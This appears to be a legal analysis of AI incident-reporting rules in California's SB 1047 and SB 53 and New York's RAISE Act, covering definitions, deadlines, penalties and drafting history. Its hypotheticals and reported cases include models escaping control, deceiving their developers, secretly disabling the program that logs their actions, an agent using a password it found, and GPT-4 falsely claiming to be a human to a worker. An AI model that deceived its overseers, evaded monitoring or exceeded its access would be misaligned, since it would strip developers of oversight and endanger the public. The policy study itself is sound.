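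The Attorney General had no duty to analyse a report, publish it or pass it on. Suppose the intruders in the example had used a flaw in software that rival developers also ran. Those rivals would have heard about it only if the Attorney General or the company chose to tell them. Under CIRCIA, CISA must review each report immediately, remove details that identify the victim and quickly share what others need to defend themselves. It must also make the report available to the appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours.

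It is less clear whether the public could have obtained a report. The California Public Records Act lets people ask to see records that state agencies hold. SB 1047 expressly exempted the safety protocols and audit reports that developers disclosed to the Attorney General, but not incident reports. The state constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access with formal findings, and the findings in SB 1047 mention only protocols and audit reports. A journalist could have argued that the Legislature would have exempted incident reports too if it had wanted them kept confidential. The Attorney General might still have withheld some or all of a report under the Act's general exemptions, which the bill did not remove.

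The bill's whistleblower section did cover publication. The Attorney General could release an employee's complaint in the public interest, but first had to remove confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. An incident report might describe exactly how intruders got past a company's defences, which could help others break in. The bill protected that information when it came from an employee but had no equivalent rule for when it came from the company, which looks like an oversight.

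A company would also have worried that its report could be used against it. Under CIRCIA, a report is exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, nobody can sue an organisation for submitting one, and no court may admit it in evidence. Governments generally may not regulate or punish the organisation using information obtained solely through the report. SB 1047 had no such protections, so the Attorney General could have used a developer's own report as evidence in a lawsuit against it.

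California should not necessarily have copied CIRCIA. An organisation that reports under CIRCIA is usually the victim of someone else's crime, while a developer whose model evades its controls and attacks a hospital is more like a factory owner after an explosion. It is hard to see why that developer's report should be unusable in court. But SB 1047 was wrong to combine the risk of publication and a lawsuit with almost no requirements for what a report had to contain. A company that feared both had every reason to write as little as possible.

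### Copies on other servers, and federal contracts

The duty covered incidents affecting a covered model or the derivatives its developer controlled. The bill did not define control. If a cloud company hosted a copy under a contract that let the developer change it or shut it down, the developer would probably control that copy. But if intruders broke into the cloud company, the 72 hours would not begin until the developer learned of the break-in.

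The GDPR requires a company that handles personal data for another company to report a breach to that company without undue delay. SB 1047 placed several duties on the operators of large computing clusters, such as identifying customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, but it did not require them to warn a developer about a break-in. A careful developer would have had to put that duty in its contracts.

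Section 22603 also did not apply to products or services to the extent that its requirements would "strictly conflict" with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. If a defence contract forbade the developer to tell anyone outside the federal government about incidents on a classified system, the developer would not have had to report them to California. A contract that only required the developer to tell the federal government first would seldom have conflicted, because the developer could usually have told both within 72 hours.

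Despite the exception, the section still applied to every use of a model that was not the subject of a federal contract, even if a federal agency had already used the same model. The bill therefore left unclear whether the exception covered the theft of a model's weights from a classified server. The stolen weights may be identical to those behind the company's commercial product, in which case the theft would endanger the public just as much as one from an ordinary server. But reporting it might disclose what the contract required the company to keep secret.

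### Remedies for a late report

Only the Attorney General could sue under section 22606. The largest penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model that cost $400 million in computing power, the maximums were $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for a later one. The penalty applied only from January 1, 2026, and only to a violation that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft of property, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety".

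The violation itself had to do this, which is a hard condition for a late report to meet. In the worked example, the thieves had the weights on Friday night and the report was not due until Tuesday, so the company's failure to report cannot have caused the theft. If the theft resulted from poor security, the Attorney General would have had a better case for the penalty under the separate duty to protect the model. Failure to report could cause harm if the thieves used the weights in an attack on Thursday that a warning on Tuesday would have prevented, but the state would have had to show that it would have acted in time.

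The wording about public safety gave the Attorney General a better argument. Concealing that criminals have a model capable of helping with a biological weapon might well be a threat to public safety, even if they never use the model. The company would have replied that the threat came from the theft, not from the failure to report it. That reply is weaker if officials could have acted usefully on a warning.

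Now take a report that arrived a month late and did no damage, because the police had caught the thieves before they ran the model. The percentage penalty is then unavailable, and section 22606 contained no smaller fine for the developer. It did contain one for operators of computing clusters, who could have paid up to $50,000 for a first failure to keep the required customer records, whether or not anyone suffered harm. Against the developer, the Attorney General could have sought

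- an injunction, such as an order to file the report and set up a proper reporting procedure;
- a declaration that the company had broken the law;
- monetary damages, which would have been small or nothing if there was no loss;
- punitive damages under section 3294 of the Civil Code, which requires oppression, fraud or malice and allows them only in addition to actual damages;
- attorney's fees and costs;
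- any other relief that the court thought appropriate.

A court would probably have hesitated to use the last of these to impose a fine, since the Legislature had attached conditions to the fine it did authorize. The bill also left other laws in force, including California's unfair competition law, which lets the Attorney General seek up to $2,500 from a business for each unlawful act. That is a trivial sum for a company that spends $100 million on training a model, and its legal fees would probably have been higher.

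CIRCIA does not impose automatic fines for late reports either. CISA can ask the organisation for information, then issue a subpoena, and then ask the Attorney General to enforce it in court. Information handed over under subpoena may go to regulators and prosecutors, so an organisation that stays silent risks losing some of the protection a prompt report would have had. SB 1047 gave prompt reports no such protection, so California could not have used that threat.

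The public could also have learned of a late report through the annual audit. The bill required auditors to record any failure they found to comply with section 22603, which included the reporting duty in subdivision (g). The developer then had to publish the audit report, with redactions only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. Employees could also have used the bill's whistleblower protections to tell the Attorney General that their company was not reporting an incident.

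## How did the reporting duty change during 2024, and what was said about it?

The 72-hour limit and the reasonable-belief trigger were in SB 1047 when Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, and both reached the final text almost word for word. Most of the rest of the reporting duty changed. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as the bill was first called, would have required reports to go to a new state office and counted any theft of a covered model's weights as an incident, even if it didn't make a disaster more likely. The table compares the introduced version with the June 5 text, the first one amended in the Assembly, and with the final text.

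| | February 7 | June 5 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Models | "a covered model" | The developer's covered model, and derivatives in its "custody, control, or possession" | The covered model, and derivatives "controlled by the developer" |
| Condition for every incident | None | None | "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" |
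| Autonomous behaviour | "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" | Behaviour that "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used" | Any "behavior other than at the request of a user" |
| Loss or misuse of weights | Any covered model | Covered models without a "limited duty exemption" | Any covered model or derivative |
| Failure of controls | Controls "designed to limit access to a hazardous capability" | Any technical or administrative controls | Any technical or administrative controls |
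| Unauthorised use | Use of "the hazardous capability" | Use of "the hazardous capability" | Use "to cause or materially enable critical harm" |
| Deadline | "the most expedient time possible", and at most 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

### The Frontier Model Division

The Frontier Model Division would have been a new office in the California Department of Technology, with power to charge developers fees to cover its costs. The February text required developers to report incidents "in a manner prescribed by" the Division, so the Division could have written the standard form that the final bill lacked. It would also have had to publish the reports without naming the companies, and other developers could have learned from them. Leaving out the names would have given little anonymity, since very few companies trained models large enough for the bill to cover.

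The Division would also have had to issue guidance on which AI safety events were likely to amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order in response. It would have appointed a committee to advise the Governor on when to proclaim an emergency. The Division would therefore have had some preparation for a report of, for example, a model attacking a water system.

In July the bill still required developers to report incidents to the Division. An official digest reproduced by Plural Policy, a site that tracks state bills, apparently describes the July 3 version, which moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a new Board of Frontier Models. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill by 11 votes to 3 on August 15, according to FastDemocracy. The committee's amendments, which Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances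 to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called "significant", abolished the Division. Wikipedia's article on the bill attributes the August changes to advice from industry.

Developers would now report to the Attorney General instead of the Division. The bill kept the Board but dropped the duty to publish anonymised reports and the guidance on emergencies. The events a developer had to report stayed the same, but the purpose of the reports changed, because they now went to an office whose main power under the bill was to sue the companies that sent them. The difference was limited, though, since the Division would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations and might well have passed on a damaging report.

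### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The early drafts relied on the term "hazardous capability". This meant a model's ability to enable a mass-casualty weapon, $500 million of damage or something comparably severe, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. In February, the bill defined an incident as "any of the following" four events, with no general condition about risk.

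The February wording covered a "sustained sequence" of unsafe autonomous behaviour but did not define "unsafe". It would probably have covered an agent that spent an afternoon deleting a customer's files without being asked. It might not have covered an agent that switched off an important safeguard with one command, because one command is hardly a "sustained sequence". The April 16 text added the requirement that the behaviour materially increase the risk of a hazardous capability being used, and "sustained" and "unsafe" were gone by mid-May at the latest. After these changes, deleting the files no longer counted, but switching off the safeguard did if the safeguard had kept people away from a hazardous capability.

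The Senate amendments also narrowed which thefts developers had to report. In February the bill required them to report the theft of any covered model's weights. By April 8 this requirement left out models with a "positive safety determination", the developer's certified conclusion that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. On April 16 the drafters renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption".

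This version suited a three-day deadline better than the final one did. The developer would have decided in advance, under penalty of perjury, whether its model was exempt. If the model was not exempt, or nobody had assessed it, any theft of its weights would have been reportable. The final text dropped the exemption and covered the weights of every covered model, but only where the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The developer would therefore have had to make the hardest judgement, whether the theft had increased that risk, in the days after the theft.

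The item on failed controls became broader in the spring. The February text covered only controls designed to limit access to a hazardous capability, but the drafters had removed that restriction by April 8. Any "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" then counted if it affected a covered model. A developer might have had to report the failure of a system that kept its chatbot from insulting customers. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and the general condition about critical harm later corrected it.

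The general condition was absent on June 5 and present by August 22. It was probably added on June 20 or July 3, because the digest that Plural Policy reproduces already describes the bill's other duties in terms of "critical harm" and no longer mentions the exemption. The condition excluded more events than any other change to the definition. The final wording also covered unauthorised use only if it was "to cause or materially enable critical harm". Under the earlier wording, a researcher who broke the terms of use to see whether a model would design a pathogen, and then deleted the answer, had arguably used the model's hazardous capability. Under the final wording, he had not used the model to cause harm, although the developer might still have had to report a failed control.

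The drafters also replaced "materially" with "demonstrably". A material increase in risk is one large enough to matter, so the April wording excluded autonomous behaviour that increased risk only slightly. The final definition had no such minimum. Although the final text was narrower in some respects, it covered small but provable increases in risk and, with the exemption gone, incidents at models that the spring drafts would have left out.

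The earlier drafts also help with the ambiguity in "by means of". When the definition read "any of the following", the listed items could only be events. The drafters later added a condition before the list but left much of the list unchanged, so a court could reasonably conclude that the items were still events. The opposing argument, that legislators who change their words usually mean to change the law, is weaker here because the drafters had another obvious purpose, to limit the duty to grave risks.

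### Whose models, and which copies

The February text required "a developer" to report each incident affecting "a covered model", but did not say that the model had to be the developer's own. A developer was anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" an AI model of any size. Read literally, the text would have required a start-up with a tiny model to report the theft of a covered model from Google within 72 hours of hearing about it. This was almost certainly unintended, and the June 5 amendments limited the duty to the developer of the affected model.

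The same amendments extended the reporting clause, which had not mentioned derivatives, to any derivative within the developer's "custody, control, or possession". By July the digest referred only to derivatives "controlled by the developer", and the final text kept that limit. For example, a company might store a customer's fine-tuned copy on its own servers under a contract that lets only the customer change it or shut it down. The company possesses the copy but arguably does not control it, so it would have had to report a break-in under the June wording but might not have had to under the final one.

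The June 5 text also reduced the number of models the duty could apply to. Until then, the bill also covered models trained with less computation if they could be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so this clause would have covered more and cheaper models each year. The drafters deleted it and added the $100 million cost threshold.

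The February definition of "developer" included a model's owner, but the final text covered only the person who performed the initial training. This left a small gap, because a company that bought a finished model outright would not have had to report its theft.

### The deadline and the penalty

The February version required a developer to notify the Division "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", with 72 hours as the outer limit. The drafters may have copied the quoted phrase from California's data-breach law, which used it at the time. The June 5 amendments rewrote the sentence and apparently dropped the phrase, which does not appear in the final text. Without it, a developer had no duty to report before the 72 hours were up.

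Early drafts also treated late reports much more harshly. Under the February draft, the Attorney General had to sue ("shall commence") on reasonable cause to believe that somebody was violating the act. From April 16, suing was optional ("may bring"). The February penalty for a first violation was up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and the court did not have to find that the violation had harmed or endangered anyone. On June 5 the drafters based the penalty on the cost of computing power and excluded violations before 2026, but they still attached no condition about harm. A developer could therefore have had to pay a penalty for a late report that did no damage, which the final text ruled out.

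### The argument over the bill

Despite these changes, incident reporting got little attention in the public argument over the bill. *California's SB-1047* (2024), from the law firm DLA Piper, listed reporting among the main requirements within two weeks of the bill's introduction. The European Audiovisual Observatory included the duty in a summary of the July version. Both described it without taking a side.

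Legislative staff gave the duty little more attention. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, summarised it in one sentence. Developers had to report without unreasonable delay and "in no event more than 72 hours later", but the summary omitted the event that started the 72 hours. The analysis examined definitions carefully, beginning with that of artificial intelligence, which it compared with state, federal and international versions.

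Supporters mainly argued that the danger was large. The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened with a letter from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks including "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The passage is an argument for regulating frontier AI in general and would support a testing requirement equally well, though an early report of autonomous behaviour could help with the risk of losing control.

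The Senate analysis listed the Chamber of Progress (a technology trade group) and a coalition of industry associations as opponents of the bill. The members of Congress who called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" were disputing its premise. If they were right, the whole bill was unnecessary, including the reporting duty, and they had no need to discuss that duty separately.

The amendments suggest where critics had more specific complaints. On June 5 the drafters stopped requiring developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability before claiming an exemption. They required "reasonable assurance" instead, and specified that this did not mean certainty. They also narrowed the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, so that it no longer covered models that people had obtained under a standard licence without negotiation. That change looks like a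 response to developers of open models, who cannot switch off copies they have given away. By the end of August the bill also no longer included the Division, the penalty of perjury or a requirement that developers publish uniform prices.

The dispute over open models probably narrowed the reporting duty too, even if nobody involved was thinking about reports. The June reporting clause took its limit on derivatives from the definition of a full shutdown, which it cited by number. Likewise, those who wanted the Division removed may only have objected to a new regulator, but removing it also removed the published incident reports from the bill.

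Commentators' priorities stayed the same until the veto. Ghaffary (2024), covering the Assembly vote for Bloomberg, described the bill as requiring companies to make sure their technology did not cause major harm. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) highlighted Newsom's concern about which models the bill covered. His veto message does not mention incident reporting.

Companies may have objected to the 72-hour limit in letters or private meetings, so this silence does not show that they agreed with it. A trade group that wanted the whole bill to fail also had more reason to attack the testing, audit and liability provisions than subdivision (g). Those provisions would have cost a developer money every year, while the reporting duty would have cost little until an incident occurred. That may also be why so many of the duty's ambiguities remained after ten rounds of amendment.

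## What did California enact instead in SB 53?

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It has been in force since January 1, 2026. Like SB 1047, it requires developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents to the state. But *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives them 15 days instead of 72 hours and covers far fewer incidents. A developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the theft unless it causes death or injury.

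### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto, led by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on June 17. The group took no position on any particular bill but recommended "adverse event reporting", medicine's term for collecting reports of harm from products already in use.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argued that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every bad outcome, so governments need a way to learn about the ones that happen. They pointed to existing American systems for reporting aircraft incidents, vehicle defects, reactions to vaccines and cyberattacks. They wrote that anyone designing such a system for AI has to decide which events to include, what a report must contain, who must or may send one, and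 who can see the information.

One of the four benefits they listed was discovering harms that nobody had predicted. A regulator does not have to list every danger in advance if it defines an incident by its result, such as material harm to life, property or financial interests. Reports from several companies could also expose a weakness that their systems share. Bommasani and colleagues recommended requiring developers to report and allowing users to do so. They also argued for starting with a narrow definition of an incident, to avoid too many reports.

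This approach differs from SB 1047's, which depended on whether an event had increased the risk of a disaster. The working group focused mostly on harm that had already occurred, although it noted that reporting systems in other fields also collect near misses. SB 53 follows the working group in focusing on actual harm, but it leaves out most near misses and much financial harm.

### From July to September 2025

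The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0. By July 8, the bill contained a reporting duty that was in some ways broader than SB 1047's. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes that text and the amendments Wiener agreed to make. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), covers the narrower September 5 text, whose definition of an incident became law unchanged.

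| | July 8 text | Amendments agreed in July | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or property damage | Same | If it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test for deception | Same | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
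| Model crosses a danger threshold for the first time | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Deadline | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | Left open | $10 million | $1 million |

The July text would have required a company to report the theft of weights from any of its foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. The duty would have applied only to companies that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, but the stolen model could be much smaller. Like the first draft of SB 1047, the July text counted thefts whether or not they made a disaster more likely.

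The row on danger thresholds covers a type of report that SB 1047 did not require. AI companies set capability levels in their own safety policies and test whether a new model has reached them. The committee quoted OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would cross its "high" risk threshold. The July amendments would have required a company to tell the Attorney General the first time one of its models crossed such a threshold, even if nothing had gone wrong, but this provision was gone by September.

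According to the committee's second analysis, the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Besides the changes in the table, they dropped independent audits and raised the revenue figure for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. The committee did not explain why reports should go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) instead of the Attorney General, but in July it had asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. SB 1047 would have required developers to report to the official who could sue them. SB 53 only partly separates those roles, because Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies.

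### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident." The table compares its four kinds with the closest items in SB 1047. Those items would have been reportable only if they also demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

| SB 53 | What must result | Closest item in SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | Theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape of weights |
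| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm, probably on a very large scale | Unauthorised use to cause or materially enable critical harm |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Autonomous behaviour that no user requested |
| A frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | No harm, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Critical failure of technical or administrative controls |

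SB 53 requires a developer to report exfiltration, the copying of model weights out of its systems, only after it learns that someone died or was injured as a result. In the earlier example, intruders copied a dangerous model on a Friday night. SB 1047 would have required a report by Tuesday. Under SB 53, the company would not have to report the theft even on Thursday, when the forensic firm confirmed that the intruders had a complete, working copy. If someone was later harmed, the company might never learn that its model was involved, because people who attack others with a stolen model have no reason to name it.

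**Catastrophic harm.** SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
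- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This class is narrower than SB 1047's critical harm, which had a $500 million damage threshold and a catch-all for harms of comparable severity. The two bills also treat cyberattacks differently. If a gang followed a model's precise instructions to black out a region and caused $3 billion of damage, SB 1047's definition would have covered the harm because the model helped with an attack on critical infrastructure. SB 53's definition probably would not, because the gang directed the attack and the model did not act without oversight. The July text had covered a model's capacity to "assist in a cyberattack". In a letter that the committee reproduced, a coalition led by the California Chamber of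 Commerce objected that ordinary software tools already had this capacity.

SB 53 fills one gap in SB 1047, whose list did not mention a catastrophe that had actually happened. It is less clear whether the harm must reach the 50-person or $1 billion figure. The more natural reading is that it must, because a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are more than 50 casualties. But a court could decide that ten deaths from a weapon that might have killed thousands are "harm resulting from" a catastrophic risk.

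SB 53 does not define **loss of control**, but the injury it causes need not be severe. If a frontier model that operates a warehouse robot stops obeying commands and breaks a technician's wrist, the developer probably has to report it. SB 1047 would have required a report only if the episode also made a mass-casualty event or something similar more likely, so SB 53 is broader here. It is much narrower where the damage is financial. If an agent escapes its operator's control and destroys $800 million worth of bank records without hurting anyone, that does not count as a loss-of-control incident, though it would have under the July text.

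**Deception** is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, but the model must deceive its own developer. Both of the committee's analyses describe a test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a bot, GPT-4 claimed to be a human with impaired vision. This would not meet the requirement, because GPT-4 deceived the worker rather than OpenAI.

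The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". If researchers build a test to see whether a model will lie to its overseers, they do not have to report that it does. But if they are testing how well the model writes software and it secretly switches off the program that records its actions, the exclusion does not apply, because they did not design that test to elicit deception. The exclusion also would not apply if the model did this during ordinary work inside the company.

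Last, the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. "Materially" sets a minimum size for the increase, which SB 1047's final definition lacked. But "demonstrates" may make SB 53 broader than SB 1047, which did not seem to cover an event that merely revealed an existing danger. Under SB 53, a model's deception can itself be the evidence that the risk is greater than the developer had thought.

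None of the five earlier hypothetical cases would be reportable under SB 53 on the facts given. Nobody was hurt when the engineer left with the weights. The spreadsheet agent used a password it had found, but it did not deceive its developer. The jailbreak, the removal of an open model's refusals and the month without monitoring caused no known injury, and SB 53 does not list failed controls alone as a reportable incident. Several of these cases could have been AI safety incidents under SB 1047.

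Employees could still tell the state about some of them. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers unauthorised access to weights that results in "damage to, or loss of, property". Stolen weights might count as lost property. But the definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, and it does not require the company to report anything.

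### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. It lacks SB 1047's reasonable-belief trigger, so a developer can more easily argue that it discovered an incident only when it had confirmed every element. But the act directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which might limit that argument.

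Suppose intruders copy a model's weights on March 2 and the company finds out that day. On June 1, attackers use the copy to make a nerve agent and injure three bystanders. On June 20, the police tell the company that they found its model on the attackers' computer, and on June 28 the company's engineers confirm that the model is theirs and was used in the attack. SB 1047 would have required a report by March 5, assuming the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires one by July 5 if the call from the police counts as discovery, or by July 13 if discovery requires the engineers' confirmation. Both SB 53 deadlines fall after the attack and after the police have linked the model to it.

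If a developer finds that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure somebody, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. According to the committee, the developer must still send the ordinary report to Cal OES within 15 days. SB 1047 had no separate deadline for emergencies.

This is an improvement, but the narrower definition of an incident greatly reduces its value. The 24-hour duty applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, which, except in cases of deception, means somebody has already been harmed. If thieves steal a model on Monday and announce that they will use it to poison a city on Wednesday, there is an imminent risk of death but apparently no critical safety incident, so neither deadline applies, though the company would surely call the police anyway.

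The drafting history probably explains this problem. When Wiener agreed to the 24-hour deadline in July, any theft of weights was a critical safety incident, so the deadline could have applied before anyone was hurt. The September amendments changed the definition but kept the deadline. The committee's September analysis still gave "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon" as an example of when a developer would have to alert law enforcement. That example may not qualify under the enacted wording, because a weapon that nobody has released yet has caused no harm.

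The Legislature also stated in the act's findings that timely reporting was essential to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The July definition served that purpose much better than the enacted one. A court could use the findings to interpret an unclear phrase, but it could hardly ignore the words "results in death or bodily injury".

### What happens to a report

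SB 1047 did not prescribe what a report had to contain. Under SB 53, Cal OES must set up a reporting mechanism that asks for

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain description;
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model.

Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its initial report may amend it but doesn't have to. SB 1047 did not address later information, but optional updates are still weaker than the mandatory ones under CIRCIA, the federal cyber incident law. If a developer reports an injury on the fifteenth day and discovers a month later how its model escaped control, SB 53 does not require it to add that explanation to its report.

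Members of the public can also report incidents, as the working group had recommended. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Public reports could matter for harm that occurs far from the developer, such as an injury in a hospital that uses the model. The law also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold.

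SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature made the formal findings needed to support the exemption, which closes the gap that SB 1047 left. SB 53 does not give a reporting company the legal protection that CIRCIA does, and nothing in it stops the state from using a report as evidence against the developer that sent it.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The law does not require them to warn other developers, who may have the same weakness.

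From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 1047 had included a similar duty until its drafters dropped the Frontier Model Division. As with that earlier plan, leaving out names may not hide a company's identity if only one or two incidents qualify in a year. Cal OES may then have to choose between identifying the company and telling legislators very little.

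Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Cal OES web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes this requirement and links to the act. The summaries could alert officials to a danger before it causes harm, but the law does not require them to list thefts or other events.

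SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if Cal OES designates one. The standard can come from a federal law, regulation or guidance document, but it must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets that standard. The federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them. But a developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal standard violates SB 53, so California could enforce federal guidance that was written as voluntary advice.

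### Who must report, and who can be fined

The reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirement that the training cost more than $100 million, so falling computing prices cannot exempt a model.

SB 53 allows fines only against large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. A start-up that has trained a frontier model and has $40 million in annual revenue must report a critical safety incident, but it faces no penalty under SB 53 if it does not. The Attorney General might still be able to use California's unfair competition law, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

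Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue. SB 1047's maximum penalty could have been far higher, but it would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 has no such condition, so the state can fine a large developer for a late report that did no damage. For a company with billions in revenue, $1 million is a small sum, and the embarrassment of a lawsuit might deter it more.

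### The reasons and the objections

The committee justified having two deadlines by arguing that different authorities need different things. In July it contrasted SB 53's 15 days with the 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act, and asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting. Its answer was to send emergencies to law enforcement, which it considered better equipped to act "swiftly and effectively", and to keep the 15 days for the report to the state. This division is sensible if the 24-hour duty covers the emergencies, but it became less convincing in September, when most thefts of weights fell outside both deadlines. The committee apparently gave no reason for choosing 15 days.

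Supporters presented the short list of incidents as a strength. Wiener called the incidents "carefully defined", and the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, called them "tightly defined". The AI company Anthropic endorsed the September bill and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that the bill would formalise what it and many rivals already did, but its examples were published safety policies and reports on new models, and did not include incident reports to a government.

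Trade groups thought even 15 days was too rigid. In a joint letter that the committee quoted in September, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that a developer might not know all the facts by then. They asked for flexibility during investigations and at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The July amendments had allowed 30 days to correct a first minor violation, but the enacted law has no correction period.

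The objection about incomplete facts is weak, because the law requires only a short description and lets the developer amend it. The objection is stronger against the requirement to explain why an incident qualifies, since working out whether a stolen model contributed to someone's injury could take months. But a developer that does not yet know this can argue that it has not discovered the incident and that the 15-day reporting period has therefore not begun.

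The same groups also wanted the bill to exclude models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. In July they had argued that a developer could not feasibly report incidents in systems it did not control. This objection is stronger, especially for open models, and the final text does not clearly resolve it. SB 1047 limited the duty to derivatives that the developer controlled, whereas SB 53 covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If a stranger downloads and modifies a model, then loses control of it and somebody is hurt, it is unclear whether the original developer must report. Any duty would begin only when the developer discovered the incident.

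In July, the Chamber of Progress, which opposed the bill outright, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and complained that companies might face investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". The harm requirements added in September largely resolve that complaint for incident reports, except in cases of deception.

SB 53 does not provide for any regular review of whether those requirements are too strict. From 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. Cal OES's annual reports will not provide such a review either, because they will cover only incidents that somebody has reported and the office has reviewed.

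## How did New York and Illinois take up the 72-hour rule?

In June 2025, less than nine months after Newsom's veto, New York's legislature passed a bill that repeated most of SB 1047's incident definition and nearly all of its reporting clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language from California's SB 53. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped SB 1047's definition. Illinois adopted the same combination of a short deadline and a short list of incidents in July 2026. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

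### The bill of June 2025

Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate. The text that both houses passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required a "large developer" to disclose each "safety incident" affecting a frontier model. The developer had 72 hours from learning of the incident, or from learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The deadline wording matches SB 1047's except for the terms used for the developer and the incident.

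The definition of an incident is almost as close.

| Part of the definition | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An actual disaster | Not listed | "a known incidence of critical harm" |
| Condition for the other four kinds | "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" | "provides demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" |
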